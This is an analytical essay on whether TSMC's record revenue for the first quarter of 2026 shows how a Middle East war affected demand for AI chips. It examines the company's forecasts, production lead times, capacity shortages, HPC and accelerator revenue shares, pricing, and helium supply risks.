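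There is little sign that they had. Their estimate was about 1 percent above the midpoint of TSMC's own pre-war forecast, converted into Taiwan dollars. After the February figures came out, market observers still thought TSMC would probably meet its target, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC February sales hit record high on strong 3nm demand* (2026). Three days before the March release, TrendForce's *TSMC March Revenue May Hit Record High* (2026) reported that institutional investors thought a record month was possible. On April 9, the broker KGI's *1Q26 財報與法說預覽* (2026) forecast first-quarter revenue of NT$1,138 billion, above the average estimate, citing strong AI demand and the weaker Taiwan dollar. TSMC's result was slightly below KGI's forecast.

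Beating the forecast by 0.8 percent was also unremarkable. In April 2025, *TSMC’s first-quarter revenue handily beats market forecast* (Blanchard and Lee, 2025) reported that TSMC had exceeded LSEG's estimate by NT$3.6 billion, which is only 0.4 percent. By the last days of a quarter, analysts have two months of actual sales, so their estimates are usually close.

### A forecast from before the war

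TSMC (2026) published its own forecast on January 15, more than six weeks before the first air strikes, so the forecast avoids the problem of timing. Its finance chief, Wendell Huang, said in the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that the midpoint of the forecast range represented 38 percent growth from a year earlier. TSMC had therefore already forecast most of the 40.6 percent growth in US dollars, which exceeded the midpoint by less than 3 percentage points.

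Subtracting January and February revenue from the forecast also gives a benchmark for March, the revenue TSMC needed that month to meet its forecast.

| NT$ billion, except the first row | Low end | Midpoint | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| January forecast (US$ billion) | 34.6 | 35.2 | 35.8 |
| Converted at NT$31.6 | 1,093.4 | 1,112.3 | 1,131.3 |
| Less January and February revenue | 718.9 | 718.9 | 718.9 |
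| Needed in March | 374.4 | 393.4 | 412.4 |
| Actual March revenue | 415.2 | 415.2 | 415.2 |
| Actual revenue above the amount needed | 10.9% | 5.5% | 0.7% |

TSMC's March sales were about NT$22 billion more than it needed to reach the middle of its forecast range, and slightly more than it needed to reach the top. The TrendForce article of April 7 converted the top of the forecast to NT$1.131 trillion, which leaves NT$412 billion for March. The same article put the amount needed at about NT$420 billion, which would make March a narrow miss but doesn't match its own conversion.

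A large loss would have shown up in this test but not in the growth rate. If the war had removed a tenth of March's revenue, growth would still have been around 30 percent, but the quarter's revenue would have fallen to the bottom of TSMC's range.

The exchange rate does not explain the result, although CNA's reporters had credited it. In March the Taiwan dollar was weaker than TSMC had assumed, but it was stronger in January and February, and the average for the quarter was almost exactly the assumed rate. If each month's sales are converted to US dollars at that month's average rate, March sales are 5.3 percent above the amount needed for the midpoint instead of 5.5 percent.

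The bigger weakness is that TSMC did not publish monthly forecasts. The calculation attributes the whole quarter's surprise to March, but TSMC may always have planned for a weak February and a very strong March. The 5.5 percent therefore does not measure how far March sales exceeded TSMC's plan for that month. Measured against the full quarter, the same NT$22 billion is a surplus of only 2 percent.

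TSMC's profit margin is further evidence that business went better than the company had planned in January. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, was 66.2 percent, above its forecast of 63 to 65 percent. TSMC attributed this mainly to cost savings and to its factories running closer to full capacity than it had expected. So at least some of the extra revenue seems to have come from making more chips and not only from charging more for them. But like the revenue forecast, the margin covers the whole quarter, and the factories may have been busier than planned before the war started.

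### How often TSMC beats its own forecast

A result above the midpoint of TSMC's forecast is less impressive because the company achieves one so regularly. In July 2025, TSMC (2025) reported quarterly revenue of US$30.07 billion, after forecasting no more than US$29.2 billion. Revenue for the next quarter was also just above the top of the forecast range (TSMC, 2025).

| Quarter | Forecast midpoint (US$ billion) | Actual revenue (US$ billion) | Above midpoint |
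|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | 25.4 | 25.53 | 0.5% |
| April–June 2025 | 28.8 | 30.07 | 4.4% |
| July–September 2025 | 32.4 | 33.10 | 2.2% |
| October–December 2025 | 32.8 | 33.73 | 2.8% |
| January–March 2026 | 35.2 | 35.90 | 2.0% |

These comparisons only work in US dollars. TSMC's forecast for the second quarter of 2025 assumed an exchange rate of NT$32.5 to the US dollar, but the Taiwan dollar strengthened to an average of about NT$31. At the assumed rate, the midpoint of the forecast was NT$936 billion, so the actual NT$933.8 billion would have looked like a slight miss. In US dollars, it was the largest beat of the five.

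TSMC's sales finished above the midpoint of its forecast in all five quarters, and above the top of the range in every quarter except the one with the earthquake. The forecasts seem to be deliberately cautious, so a result exactly at the midpoint would have been a bad sign. Sales in the first quarter of 2026 beat the midpoint by 2.0 percent, which was ordinary, though a little less than in the three quarters before. The margin fell again the following quarter, to 1.5 percent, based on the results TSMC (2026) published in July. Five quarters are too few to tell whether differences of this size mean anything.

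They do give a rough idea of how large a loss the test could miss. Suppose that without the war TSMC would have beaten its midpoint by 4.4 percent, as it did in the second quarter of 2025. Its revenue would have been about US$36.75 billion, US$0.85 billion more than it reported. The war would then have cost TSMC about 6 percent of its March sales, and its quarterly revenue would still have been slightly above its forecast.

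Total revenue can also grow while sales in one part of the business fall. According to KGI, Qualcomm, which designs phone processors, had cut its orders because expensive memory chips were hurting phone sales. Broadcom and MediaTek had increased their orders for 3-nanometer chips, which KGI took as evidence of strong demand for Google's custom AI processors. KGI did not blame the war for Qualcomm's cuts, but if the war had also led a phone maker to cut its orders, TSMC's total revenue could still have met the January forecast.

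The comparison with the January forecast supports a narrower conclusion than the one in Bloomberg's headline. TSMC's sales did not fall short of its pre-war plans, and it is unlikely to have lost 10 percent or more of its March sales. A loss of a few percent would have been within the normal variation of its results. These conclusions apply to chips that TSMC sold in March, which customers may have ordered long before the war.

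## Why March sales reflect earlier orders and factory capacity

Chips take months to make, so TSMC had started most of those it delivered in March 2026 before the war. Demand for its leading-edge chips also exceeded what it could produce, so customers could have cut back somewhat without reducing its sales.

### From forecast to revenue

An AI accelerator takes years to go from first design to TSMC's sales figures. In TSMC's January earnings call, chairman and chief executive C.C. Wei said that a chip designer needs two or three years to prepare for a new process, then another one or two years to bring an approved product to full production. On that timeline, the designer of an accelerator that reached full production in March 2026 would have started work between early 2021 and early 2023.

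During that time the designer tells TSMC how many chips it expects to need. TSMC plans its factories around these forecasts and compares them with what cloud providers expect to buy. By January, cloud providers were also asking TSMC directly for capacity. Closer to production, the designer turns its forecast into an order for wafers, the silicon discs on which TSMC makes chips.

The factory builds the circuits on each wafer layer by layer. After the wafer is tested and cut into separate chips, the good ones go through advanced packaging and a final test, at TSMC or another company. A shortage at any step can delay the rest. Wei said in TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that testing machines were scarce by July because some customers' products needed more of them.

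TSMC records revenue from this work only when the customer gains control of the goods, generally when they arrive at a place the customer has chosen. Payment is usually due about a month later. If another company does the packaging, TSMC could deliver the wafers to that company and record its revenue before the accelerator is finished.

### When TSMC started the chips it sold in March

TSMC gave no production times in its January and April earnings calls, but its inventory allows a rough estimate. At the end of 2025, TSMC had 74 days of inventory, meaning its stock had cost about as much to make as the chips it sold in 74 days. The stock was worth NT$288.1 billion in TSMC's accounts, of which 65 percent (NT$188.0 billion) was unfinished chips, 10 percent was finished goods, and the rest was raw materials, supplies and spare parts. The unfinished chips therefore represented about 48 days of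 sales and the finished ones about 8.

But 48 days understates the production time, because TSMC has spent only part of the final cost of an unfinished chip. If it spends the money evenly over production, it has spent half the final cost of the average unfinished chip, and production takes twice as long, about 97 days. Production could take as little as 48 days only if TSMC spent each chip's full cost on the first day of production.

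| | If costs build up evenly | If all costs come on the first day |
|---|---|---|
| Production | 97 days | 48 days |
| Wait before delivery | 8 days | 8 days |
| Total | 105 days | 56 days |
| Start date of a chip delivered on March 1 | November 16 | January 4 |
| Start date of a chip delivered on March 31 | December 16 | February 3 |

The estimate is an average for all of TSMC's products. AI accelerators probably take longer, because they use complex processes and need advanced packaging. But the stock may include wafers that TSMC had paused for a customer or started early for a new process, which would make production look slower than it is. The estimate doesn't need to be very precise, because any chip that TSMC started after the first air strikes and delivered by March 31 took no more than 31 days to make.

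Customers ordered the chips before production began, because TSMC has little reason to start making an accelerator without an order. The orders behind March's sales probably date from mid-December at the latest, and customers waiting for scarce capacity would have ordered sooner.

This also explains how TSMC could forecast its first-quarter revenue with a range of less than 2 percent either side of the midpoint. Based on the 105-day estimate, by January 15 it had already started making the chips it would deliver through the end of April. Its sales slightly exceeded the range, which showed that production had gone well and customers had accepted their chips, but was little evidence about new orders.

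By the same estimate, chips that TSMC started making after the war began would not have reached customers until mid-June, so even its second-quarter revenue would include less than three weeks of their sales.

### What customers could still change in March

A customer that wanted to spend less in March could have refused or postponed a delivery, but that would have been expensive. Nobody else could easily use a chip built to that customer's design, so TSMC would presumably have demanded payment for the work it had done. TSMC's contracts are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much a cancellation costs or how much notice it requires.

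Canceling wafers that TSMC had not yet started would have been easier, but it would have taken longer to affect revenue. If a customer had canceled on the day the war began, TSMC's sales would not have fallen until about mid-June, two months after the April report.

Some customers had also paid deposits to keep their share of TSMC's capacity. TSMC held NT$189.9 billion in these deposits at the end of 2025, equal to 5 percent of its revenue for the year. Once a customer has met the terms of its agreement, it and TSMC decide together whether TSMC refunds the deposit or deducts it from the customer's bills. A customer that broke the agreement would presumably risk losing money.

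The deposits had shrunk by about a third from NT$291.1 billion a year earlier, so customers had less money at stake when the war began. The decline does not necessarily mean that demand was weaker, since TSMC returns deposits as customers fulfill old agreements. The shortage probably gave customers a stronger reason than the deposits to keep their orders, because a company that canceled during a brief scare might have had to wait a long time to get the capacity back.

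A customer could also have asked TSMC to pause wafers partway through production. Paused wafers add to inventory, and TSMC's inventory rose from 74 days to 80 in the first quarter. TSMC attributed the increase to the start of 2-nanometer production and strong demand for 3-nanometer chips. That explanation is plausible, because a new process fills a factory with unfinished wafers before it brings in much revenue. But we can't rule out some pauses from the inventory total alone.

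### How a shortage hides a fall in demand

Even after the delay has passed, lower demand may not reduce sales. Suppose TSMC can make 100 chips a month and customers want 130. It will sell 100, because its sales depend on whichever is smaller:

sales = price × the smaller of demand and capacity

If TSMC can make 100 chips and demand falls by 20 percent, from 130 chips to 104, it still sells 100, and the shortage shrinks from 30 chips to 4.

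| Fall in demand | Chips customers want | Chips TSMC sells | Unfilled demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 130 | 100 | 30 |
| 10% | 117 | 100 | 17 |
| 20% | 104 | 100 | 4 |
| 23% | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 30% | 91 | 91 | 0 |
| 40% | 78 | 78 | 0 |

Sales start to fall only when demand drops below capacity. In this example, demand would have to drop from 130 to below 100, a fall of more than 23 percent. With a larger shortage, demand can fall further before sales do.

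In many markets, a shortage also raises prices, and falling demand lowers them. TSMC tries to avoid such swings. Wei said in TSMC's July call that he did not want to drive customers out of business with sudden price increases. If TSMC keeps its prices steady, a moderate fall in demand will change neither the price nor the number of chips sold.

The model also limits what we can infer from the January forecast. Comparing March sales with that forecast showed that a loss of 10 percent or more in sales was unlikely. But if demand was 30 percent above capacity, it would have had to fall by 31 percent before sales fell by 10 percent. A large drop in demand could therefore have gone unnoticed, even if TSMC's customers had been able to change their orders immediately.

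The example treats unfilled demand as lost, but many customers keep waiting. Suppose TSMC has a backlog of 60 chips and demand then falls from 130 a month to 80. It can still sell 100 a month for three months by filling 20 old orders each month along with the 80 new ones. The backlog would give less protection in a serious crisis, because customers would cancel old orders as well as place fewer new ones.

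TSMC's factories may also have stayed full while customers cut orders in 2022. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC says production capacity fully utilized despite order cut report* (2022) describes how TSMC said that September that its factories were full, after a media report that four major customers had reduced their orders. A factory can stay full after such cuts if enough orders remain to fill it. TSMC's annual revenue fell in 2023.

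In a shortage, growth depends on how quickly TSMC adds capacity and how much it earns from each wafer. TSMC shipped the equivalent of 15.0 million 12-inch wafers in 2025, 16 percent more than in 2024 (TSMC, 2026). Its revenue rose 35.9 percent in US dollars, so revenue per wafer, including packaging and other services, rose about 17 percent. Part of that increase came from newer processes, for which TSMC charges more. New factories take two or three years to build, so any that opened by March 2026 resulted from decisions made in early 2024 or before. Rapid growth in March could therefore reflect old investment decisions and a more expensive mix of chips, even if current demand had weakened.

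The model does not fit all of TSMC's business. TSMC's factories could have made more than 17 million wafers in 2025, but it shipped less than 88 percent of that number. Some production lines evidently had spare capacity, most likely those for older processes. In July, Wei said older chips were scarce only where AI data centers needed them, such as chips that manage power. Demand for many other older chips was not especially strong. If the war had reduced demand for those, TSMC's sales would have fallen once the delay had passed. A shortage was more likely to hide a fall in demand for chips made with 3- and 5-nanometer processes, which brought in 61 percent of TSMC's wafer revenue in the first quarter.

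Freed capacity also helps only if another customer can use it. TSMC can shift some production between its 3-, 5- and 7-nanometer processes, and phone makers were competing with AI companies for wafers. A company whose chip was already in production could take extra wafers fairly quickly. But TSMC couldn't turn a half-finished Nvidia chip into an Apple one, so if a customer had suddenly refused its deliveries in March, sales would have been lower despite the shortage.

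### How severe the shortage was

The shortage began well before the war. On a call in January, Brett Simpson of Arete Research said that TSMC had been unable to make enough chips for its AI customers since 2024. Laura Chen of Citigroup asked whether a lack of electricity might hold back new data centers. Wei said he had asked cloud providers the same question, and they told him that they had been working on their power supply for five or six years and that TSMC's silicon was now the bottleneck.

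That reply fits poorly with the shortage of transformers and switchgear that was delaying American data centers in April, though the big cloud providers may have prepared better than other builders. If electrical equipment was the limit, some buyers could not have used all the chips they were asking for, and the chip shortage was smaller than Wei had heard.

TSMC's inventory partly supports his account. Its finished goods fell 16 percent in value during 2025, while its annual revenue grew 32 percent in Taiwan dollars. Chips were evidently not piling up at TSMC before the war, though its customers may have been accumulating them.

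On April 16, six days after the sales report, Wei said capacity was "very tight" for both wafers and advanced packaging. He expected little relief soon, because a new factory takes two to three years to build and another one or two to reach full output. In January he had said the year's investment would add almost nothing to production in 2026 and only a little in 2027. In the meantime, TSMC could make more chips mainly by running its factories more efficiently and by converting 5-nanometer equipment to 3-nanometer production.

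TSMC's investment decisions are stronger evidence of a shortage than its executives' descriptions. TSMC normally stops adding capacity for a process once it reaches its target. In April it said it would make an exception for 3-nanometer chips by adding factories in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan, which would start production in 2027 and 2028. TSMC would lose a lot of money on these factories if demand did not last, so the decision shows that it believed in the shortage, though it could have been wrong about how long the shortage would continue.

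Some customers were also looking elsewhere. In April, Gokul Hariharan of JPMorgan suggested that TSMC was losing some business, mainly because its capacity was tight. He mentioned Elon Musk, whose companies had signed deals with Samsung and were planning their own chip factory. Wei responded that Tesla was still a customer. By July, he welcomed packaging technology from Intel, a competitor, because TSMC's shortage of packaging capacity was limiting its customers' growth. TSMC could sell more wafers if another company packaged them, but Wei probably would not have encouraged a rival if TSMC had spare packaging capacity.

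Nobody outside the company knows how large the shortage was. Robert Sanders of Deutsche Bank said in July that he thought analysts were assuming demand for chips of 3 nanometers and below was 30 to 50 percent above what TSMC could supply. Wei would not give a number but called the gap "very big". If demand were 50 percent above capacity, it would have to drop by 33 percent before sales began to fall. The gap in March may have been different, and its size would have depended on how many of the orders were real.

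### What busier factories can show

The higher-than-expected capacity utilization behind TSMC's first-quarter profit margin would be good evidence of growing demand only if its factories had started with idle machines that new orders could put to work. When customers already want more than a factory can make, extra orders only lengthen the queue. To produce more, the factory has to lose less time to repairs, move wafers between machines faster or otherwise improve its production.

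Suppose TSMC had expected to make 95 chips on equipment that could produce 100, but made 98. Its utilization would be 3 percentage points higher than expected, and its sales about 3 percent higher. If demand fell from 130 chips to 110 at the same time, TSMC would still sell all 98, so its results would be better than planned even though its customers wanted fewer chips.

The better utilization may instead have come from older production lines that had room for more orders. In that case, demand did rise, but perhaps for car or household electronics chips rather than AI accelerators. Because TSMC reported only its overall utilization, not a breakdown by process, the improvement doesn't show whether demand for AI chips rose or fell during the quarter.

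### Whether customers ordered more than they needed

Shortages give customers a reason to order more than they need. If a chip designer needs 100 wafers and expects TSMC to fill only three quarters of any order, it can ask for 133 and hope to receive 100. When many customers do this, their orders make the shortage look worse than it is. They may also start canceling at the same time once they believe chips are becoming easier to get.

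Inflated orders would make TSMC's sales more vulnerable than the capacity example suggests. If customers order 130 chips but need only 110, sales will begin to fall after a 9 percent drop in what they need, instead of 23 percent. If they need only 100, any drop will reduce sales. But customers might accept more chips than they could use for a while and store the rest, so TSMC's revenue could remain high after real demand had fallen.

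In July Wei said he believed each customer was telling him the truth about the demand it expected, but that "all the truth together is not a truth". Chief executives have to be ambitious, he said, so TSMC had to judge for itself how much to build. If several AI companies expect to win the same business, each will ask for enough chips to serve it, and their combined forecasts will be too high even if none of them has exaggerated.

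Orders can also depend on money from the companies selling the chips. On the July call, Jim Fontanelli of Arete Research pointed out that some of TSMC's direct customers were financing or investing in AI demand. An AI company that buys chips with its supplier's money may need them, but might have to buy fewer if that money stopped. Wei said TSMC did not do this itself.

Wei guarded against inflated orders mainly by asking the cloud providers about their business. When Hariharan raised fears of an AI bubble in January, Wei said he was "very nervous" too, because TSMC was preparing to invest US$52 billion to US$56 billion in 2026 and a careless decision could be disastrous. He had therefore spent much of the previous three or four months talking to TSMC's customers and the cloud providers. They showed him evidence that AI was helping their businesses, he said, and one described how AI benefited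 its social media and software. He also checked their finances and concluded they were "very rich".

TSMC had good reason to ask hard questions, since it would bear the loss from any factory it did not need. The cloud providers had less reason to answer cautiously, because if they persuaded TSMC to build too much, they would have plenty of chips to choose from. Wei also wanted to verify these same companies' plans. Talking to them could reveal that a chip designer had exaggerated, but was less likely to reveal that they had done so themselves.

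The cloud providers' finances were easier to check independently because the biggest providers publish accounts, but a rich company can still change its spending plans. Wei also looked for physical evidence. In January he said that TSMC had examined the supply of turbines, server racks and cooling systems, and in July he said that it was tracking data center construction to make sure its chips did not end up in storage. Construction is harder to exaggerate than a sales forecast, but a completed building shows only that its owner can install the chips. The owner may still find that they don't earn enough to justify buying more.

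The January checks took place six weeks before the war began, so they can't show how it affected demand. In April, Wei said that TSMC had double-checked demand with its customers and the cloud providers and that their outlook was "very positive". He also acknowledged that events in the Middle East had made the economy more uncertain. This check was more relevant to wartime demand than March revenue because it covered buyers' current plans. But Wei gave no figures, and investors had to rely on a seller's account of private conversations with its buyers.

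### Earlier signs of a fall in demand

Several other measures could reveal a fall in demand before TSMC's revenue does.

| Sign | What would happen if demand fell | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellations | Customers would withdraw orders for wafers that TSMC had not started | Companies seldom announce them |
| Waiting times | TSMC could offer earlier delivery dates for new orders | They also shorten when TSMC adds capacity |
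| GPU rental prices | Cloud companies would charge less per hour to avoid leaving chips idle | Older GPUs get cheaper anyway as better ones arrive |
| Revised forecasts | Cloud providers would lower their spending plans, and chip designers their sales forecasts | Companies usually update them only once a quarter |

GPU rental prices can react fastest, because a cloud company can change them without waiting for a factory. They reflect how much computing power AI companies want now, while an order for new chips depends on what a cloud provider expects to need later. But a war could also raise rental prices by making electricity more expensive or delaying new data centers, even if customers wanted less computing power. Many large users also have long contracts, so their needs may not affect the prices other customers pay.

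Cancellations and waiting times are closer to TSMC's own business. In the capacity example, a 20 percent fall in demand leaves sales unchanged but almost empties the queue. Someone who could see the queue would notice the drop immediately, but TSMC's monthly sales reports don't include the queue. An investor would have to rely on customers' statements or suppliers' reports, which may cover only a small part of the market.

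Late payments could be another warning sign, especially if expensive credit had left customers short of cash. TSMC took an average of 26 days to collect payment in the first quarter, the same as in the previous quarter, so its direct customers do not seem to have had trouble paying. But this is weak evidence about smaller cloud companies, since most of them do not buy from TSMC directly.

TSMC's full-year forecast was more informative about demand than its second-quarter guidance. When TSMC published the guidance on April 16, it had probably already started all the chips it would deliver by the end of July. The full-year forecast also included chips for the autumn and winter that customers could still cancel. TSMC raised that forecast the same day, almost seven weeks into the war.

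## How much of the revenue came from AI chips

TSMC's April 10 report did not name any products, so the 35 percent increase could have come from chips for AI, phones or cars. Reporters who linked it to AI could not check this until TSMC broke down its first-quarter revenue on April 16.

### The breakdown of April 16

TSMC reported that HPC provided 61 percent of first-quarter revenue and that HPC revenue grew 20 percent from the previous quarter. Smartphone chips provided 26 percent, and revenue from them fell 11 percent. The table shows these shares and the previous quarter's multiplied by TSMC's total revenue for each quarter.

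| | Oct–Dec 2025 share | NT$ billion | Jan–Mar 2026 share | NT$ billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPC | 55% | 575 | 61% | 692 |
| Smartphones | 32% | 335 | 26% | 295 |
| Everything else | 13% | 136 | 13% | 147 |
| Total | 100% | 1,046 | 100% | 1,134 |

HPC revenue rose by almost NT$120 billion, but total revenue rose by only NT$88 billion because TSMC's other revenue fell from about NT$471 billion to NT$442 billion. TSMC rounds HPC's share of revenue to a whole percentage, so the HPC increase could be anything from NT$105 billion to NT$127 billion, but even the lowest figure exceeds the rise in total revenue. A weaker Taiwan dollar added a little to the increase, and in US dollars HPC revenue grew about 18 percent.

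The headlines of April 10 compared sales with a year earlier, and HPC accounted for a smaller share of growth on that comparison. TSMC put HPC at 58 percent of revenue for 2025 as a whole. If its share was the same in the first quarter of 2025, HPC revenue grew from about NT$487 billion to NT$692 billion in a year, accounting for 70 percent of TSMC's total growth, while revenue from everything else grew by roughly a quarter. If its share was 60 percent, HPC accounted for 64 percent of the growth. TVBS News was therefore wrong to attribute the growth "almost entirely" to AI chips, even if every HPC chip counts as an AI chip.

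TSMC also divides its wafer revenue by process. The 3-nanometer process provided 25 percent in the first quarter and the 5-nanometer process 36 percent, compared with 28 and 35 percent in the previous quarter. Their combined 61 percent matches HPC's share of total revenue only by coincidence. Phone makers also use the 3-nanometer process, which probably explains why its share fell while HPC was growing. AI accelerators were important for the older 5-nanometer process, as heise's *TSMC achieves record revenue and doesn't believe in a bursting AI bubble* noted in 2025.

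On April 10, Charles Shum credited "sustained strong demand" for both the 3-nanometer and 5-nanometer processes. If wafer revenue grew in line with total revenue, sales of 5-nanometer chips rose about 12 percent from the previous quarter, while sales of 3-nanometer chips fell about 3 percent. That small fall could be due to rounding, but 3-nanometer chips still seem to have contributed little to the quarter's growth.

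### Why phone chip sales fell

The 11 percent fall in TSMC's smartphone revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was probably mostly seasonal, rather than a consumer reaction to the war late in the quarter. Apple launches new iPhones in the autumn, and TSMC's smartphone revenue had risen 11 percent in the last quarter of 2025. After the fall, it was about 1 percent lower than in the third quarter of 2025.

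Expensive memory chips were another cause. AI servers need memory, as phones and PCs do, so the AI boom may itself have made phones more expensive. Because of memory prices, Wei expected in January that the number of phones and PCs sold would barely grow. He foresaw no effect on TSMC, whose phone processors go mostly into high-end models, because buyers of those care less about the price of components. But in April, when asked about memory prices, he said that TSMC "did see a little bit softer market" in phones and PCs, though high-end phones were still doing better.

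Wei had warned about component prices six weeks before the war, so the weakness in phones is poor evidence that the war was hurting demand. The war may still have been hurting it, and in April Wei named the Middle East as a separate risk.

The breakdown also weakens Wu's suggestion that TSMC's total sales might ease concerns about gadgets like the iPhone, because HPC revenue grew enough to hide a fall in phone chip revenue.

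### Why HPC is not the same as AI

The HPC category includes processors for laptops and game consoles as well as Nvidia's accelerators, so a strong quarter for PCs would raise HPC revenue even if cloud providers' chip purchases stayed flat.

Other HPC chips are hard to classify. In January, Charlie Chan of Morgan Stanley asked about TSMC's business outside AI, giving networking chips and ordinary servers as examples. Wei replied that TSMC calls such chips non-AI but that they are related to AI. Accelerators in a data center exchange data with each other, so a company that installs more of them also needs more networking chips.

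TSMC's narrower category, AI accelerators, omits some chips that AI data centers need. In January TSMC said accelerators had provided a "high-teens percent" of its 2025 revenue. If that means 17 to 19 percent, they brought in US$21 billion to US$23 billion of the US$122 billion total. HPC as a whole brought in about US$71 billion, so accelerators made up less than a third of it.

The accelerator figure leaves out all CPUs, including those in AI servers. In April, Charles Shi of Needham asked whether TSMC would start counting them. Wei said TSMC might include CPUs someday but could not distinguish a CPU for an AI server from one for a conventional server. TSMC only makes the chip, and the chip's designer can sell the same CPU for a server that handles company email or for one that feeds data to GPUs. Data center GPUs are easier to classify because they have fewer other uses.

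This omission became more important in 2026 with the spread of agentic AI, which carries out tasks instead of only answering questions. On the July call, Wei said agentic AI was reviving the role of CPUs in AI data centers, creating demand on top of the demand for accelerators. Laura Chen of Citigroup asked him to compare the growth of the two, but he gave no figures. He said TSMC was working with its customers to balance wafer supply between CPUs, GPUs and other accelerators. In October, according to a Chinese transcript on the news site Wallstreetcn, he again listed CPUs for agentic AI and networking chips separately from accelerators.

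Nvidia's purchases also suggest that the accelerator category is narrow. Client A, almost certainly Nvidia, provided 19 percent of TSMC's revenue in 2025. That is at least as much as TSMC attributed to all accelerators, even though Broadcom, AMD and others bought accelerators too. Some of Nvidia's purchases must be products outside the category, such as graphics chips for gaming, CPUs and networking chips. TSMC may also count some of its work on accelerators, such as packaging, elsewhere. Outsiders can't tell how much of the gap each explains.

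### Estimates for early 2026

TSMC's April and July results did not give accelerators' share of its 2026 revenue, only hints about their growth. In January the company forecast that accelerator revenue would grow at an average annual rate in the mid-to-high fifties percent between 2024 and 2029. In April Wei moved this toward the high fifties, and in July he declined to give a number but said growth would be "stronger than what we said before". By October he thought the earlier estimate might be conservative, according to EconoTimes' *TSMC Projects 58% Fourth-Quarter Revenue Growth as Expansion Weighs on Margins* (2026).

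These statements and the breakdown of April 16 allow some rough estimates for the first quarter.

| Assumption | Accelerators' share of revenue | US$ billion |
|---|---|---|
| Same share as in 2025 | 17–19% | 6.1–6.8 |
| In 2026, accelerators grow 55–59% and total revenue 30% | 20–23% | 7.3–8.3 |
| Accelerators provided all of HPC's growth since the previous quarter | 25–27% | 9.1–9.8 |
| All HPC chips, for comparison | 61% | 21.9 |

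The middle estimate seems the most reasonable, although it applies a five-year average growth rate to a single year. The estimate of 25 to 27 percent is probably too high, since it assumes that sales of networking chips and CPUs did not grow. But that estimate also starts from the average share for 2025, and accelerators may already have provided a larger share by the end of that year. Analysts expected Nvidia alone to provide 22 percent of TSMC's 2026 revenue, which also suggests that the true share was above 20 percent, even if Nvidia buys other chips too.

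If accelerators had the same share of revenue in early 2025 as in the whole of that year, they provided about 30 percent of TSMC's growth over the following 12 months on the middle estimate, and just under half on the highest. If their share was lower in early 2025, they contributed more. Adding networking chips and server CPUs used for AI must make the contribution larger, but TSMC's figures don't show by how much.

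Total revenue is a weak test of AI demand because accelerators make up a small share of it. If accelerators provided 22 percent of revenue, a 10 percent fall in their sales would reduce TSMC's total by 2.2 percent. The comparison with TSMC's January forecast could have failed to reveal a loss of about 6 percent of March revenue, or NT$25 billion. If that loss had come entirely from accelerators, their March sales would have been 27 percent lower than without the war.

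A loss of NT$25 billion would not have been noticeable in the HPC figure either, because it is less than 4 percent of HPC revenue for the quarter. Without the loss, HPC revenue would have grown about 25 percent instead of 20 percent, and nobody outside TSMC knew which to expect. The breakdown also has no separate figure for March, so HPC sales may have grown mainly in January and February, before the war.

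### Higher prices or more chips

In 2025, TSMC's revenue per wafer grew about as fast as the number of wafers, so a 20 percent rise in HPC revenue does not mean that TSMC made 20 percent more HPC chips.

Some of the growth in revenue per wafer came from packaging, which adds revenue without adding wafers. TSMC said advanced packaging provided about 8 percent of its revenue in 2024 and slightly more than 10 percent in 2025, and it expected a low-teens percentage in 2026. Packaging revenue therefore grew by at least US$5 billion in 2025, out of total growth of about US$32 billion. Most accelerators need advanced packaging, so this growth probably reflects AI demand.

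Much less is known about price increases. In October 2025 heise reported that TSMC was expected to charge more while it expanded its factories. TSMC said in January that its prices would be "strategic, not opportunistic", and in April Wei said that the company did not change them dramatically. Neither statement rules out an increase, and TSMC gave no figure for one in its April or July calls.

A range for the effect of price increases is easier to estimate than an exact figure. TSMC's first-quarter revenue was 40.6 percent higher than a year earlier in US dollars. If TSMC had raised all its prices by 5 percent, larger volumes and a more expensive mix of products would still have increased revenue by 34 percent, or by 28 percent if it had raised prices by 10 percent. In either case, revenue growth would overstate the growth in output, but most of the revenue growth would not be due to higher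 prices.

TSMC may have raised prices, but its profit margin isn't enough to confirm it. The gross margin rose from 62.3 percent in the last quarter of 2025 to 66.2 percent in the first quarter of 2026. A 5 percent price increase with no change in costs would have raised it to about 64 percent, so an increase of that size could explain part of the rise. But TSMC did not mention prices when it explained the higher margin.

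Revenue can grow much faster when suppliers raise prices during a shortage, as memory makers have done. On the July call, Wei joked that he was jealous of a memory company's 86 percent gross margin; TSMC's was 67.7 percent. TSMC avoids sudden price increases, so its revenue is a better guide to output than a memory maker's. Even so, any price increase it had agreed with customers before the war would have raised March revenue regardless of how the war affected their plans.

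## Whether the war threatened TSMC's materials and energy

The war cut Taiwan off from Qatar, its largest supplier of both LNG and helium. If either had run short, TSMC's sales would have fallen even with customers still waiting for chips, and investors might have mistaken a supply failure for falling demand.

Because advanced chips were in short supply, a moderate fall in demand might not have shown in TSMC's sales, but a fall in output would have. A stoppage would also affect sales sooner than a canceled order, because it delays every wafer in the factory, including those almost finished. Three lost days in March would have delayed about a tenth of the month's production, though TSMC could have made up part of the shortfall with finished chips.

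March revenue is therefore fairly good evidence that TSMC's factories kept running that month. The first-quarter profit margin also supports this. A factory short of gas or power has to leave machines idle, and TSMC's machines were busier than it had expected. But steady production in March does not show how long supplies would have lasted.

### Helium

Chipmakers use helium to control the temperature of wafers and to find leaks in their equipment, according to Taiwan News. Helium conducts heat well without reacting with the chip, and its tiny atoms slip through holes too small for most other gases. *Crisis in the Strait of Hormuz* (Simorre, 2026), a paper for the French institute Ifri, found no viable large-scale substitute for it.

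Qatar's natural gas contains a little helium. When a plant cools the gas to make LNG, the helium stays gaseous and the plant can separate it, so if Qatar stops making LNG, it also stops making helium. Iranian drones hit Qatar's Ras Laffan complex on March 2, and ballistic missiles hit it on March 18. With the Strait of Hormuz closed, even undamaged equipment could do little to supply customers abroad.

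Qatar produced 63 million cubic meters of helium in 2025, a third of world output, according to *Helium shortage threatens semiconductor industry* (Aris, 2026). Each month that Qatar's production was shut down therefore removed about 5.2 million cubic meters from the market, and by mid-March the price had doubled. DW's *Iran war triggers helium shortage, hits semiconductor supply* (2026) warned that the shortage could slow chip production worldwide. Oman Observer's *A helium shortage threatens the chip industry* reported that Qatar might need years to rebuild its damaged helium production lines.

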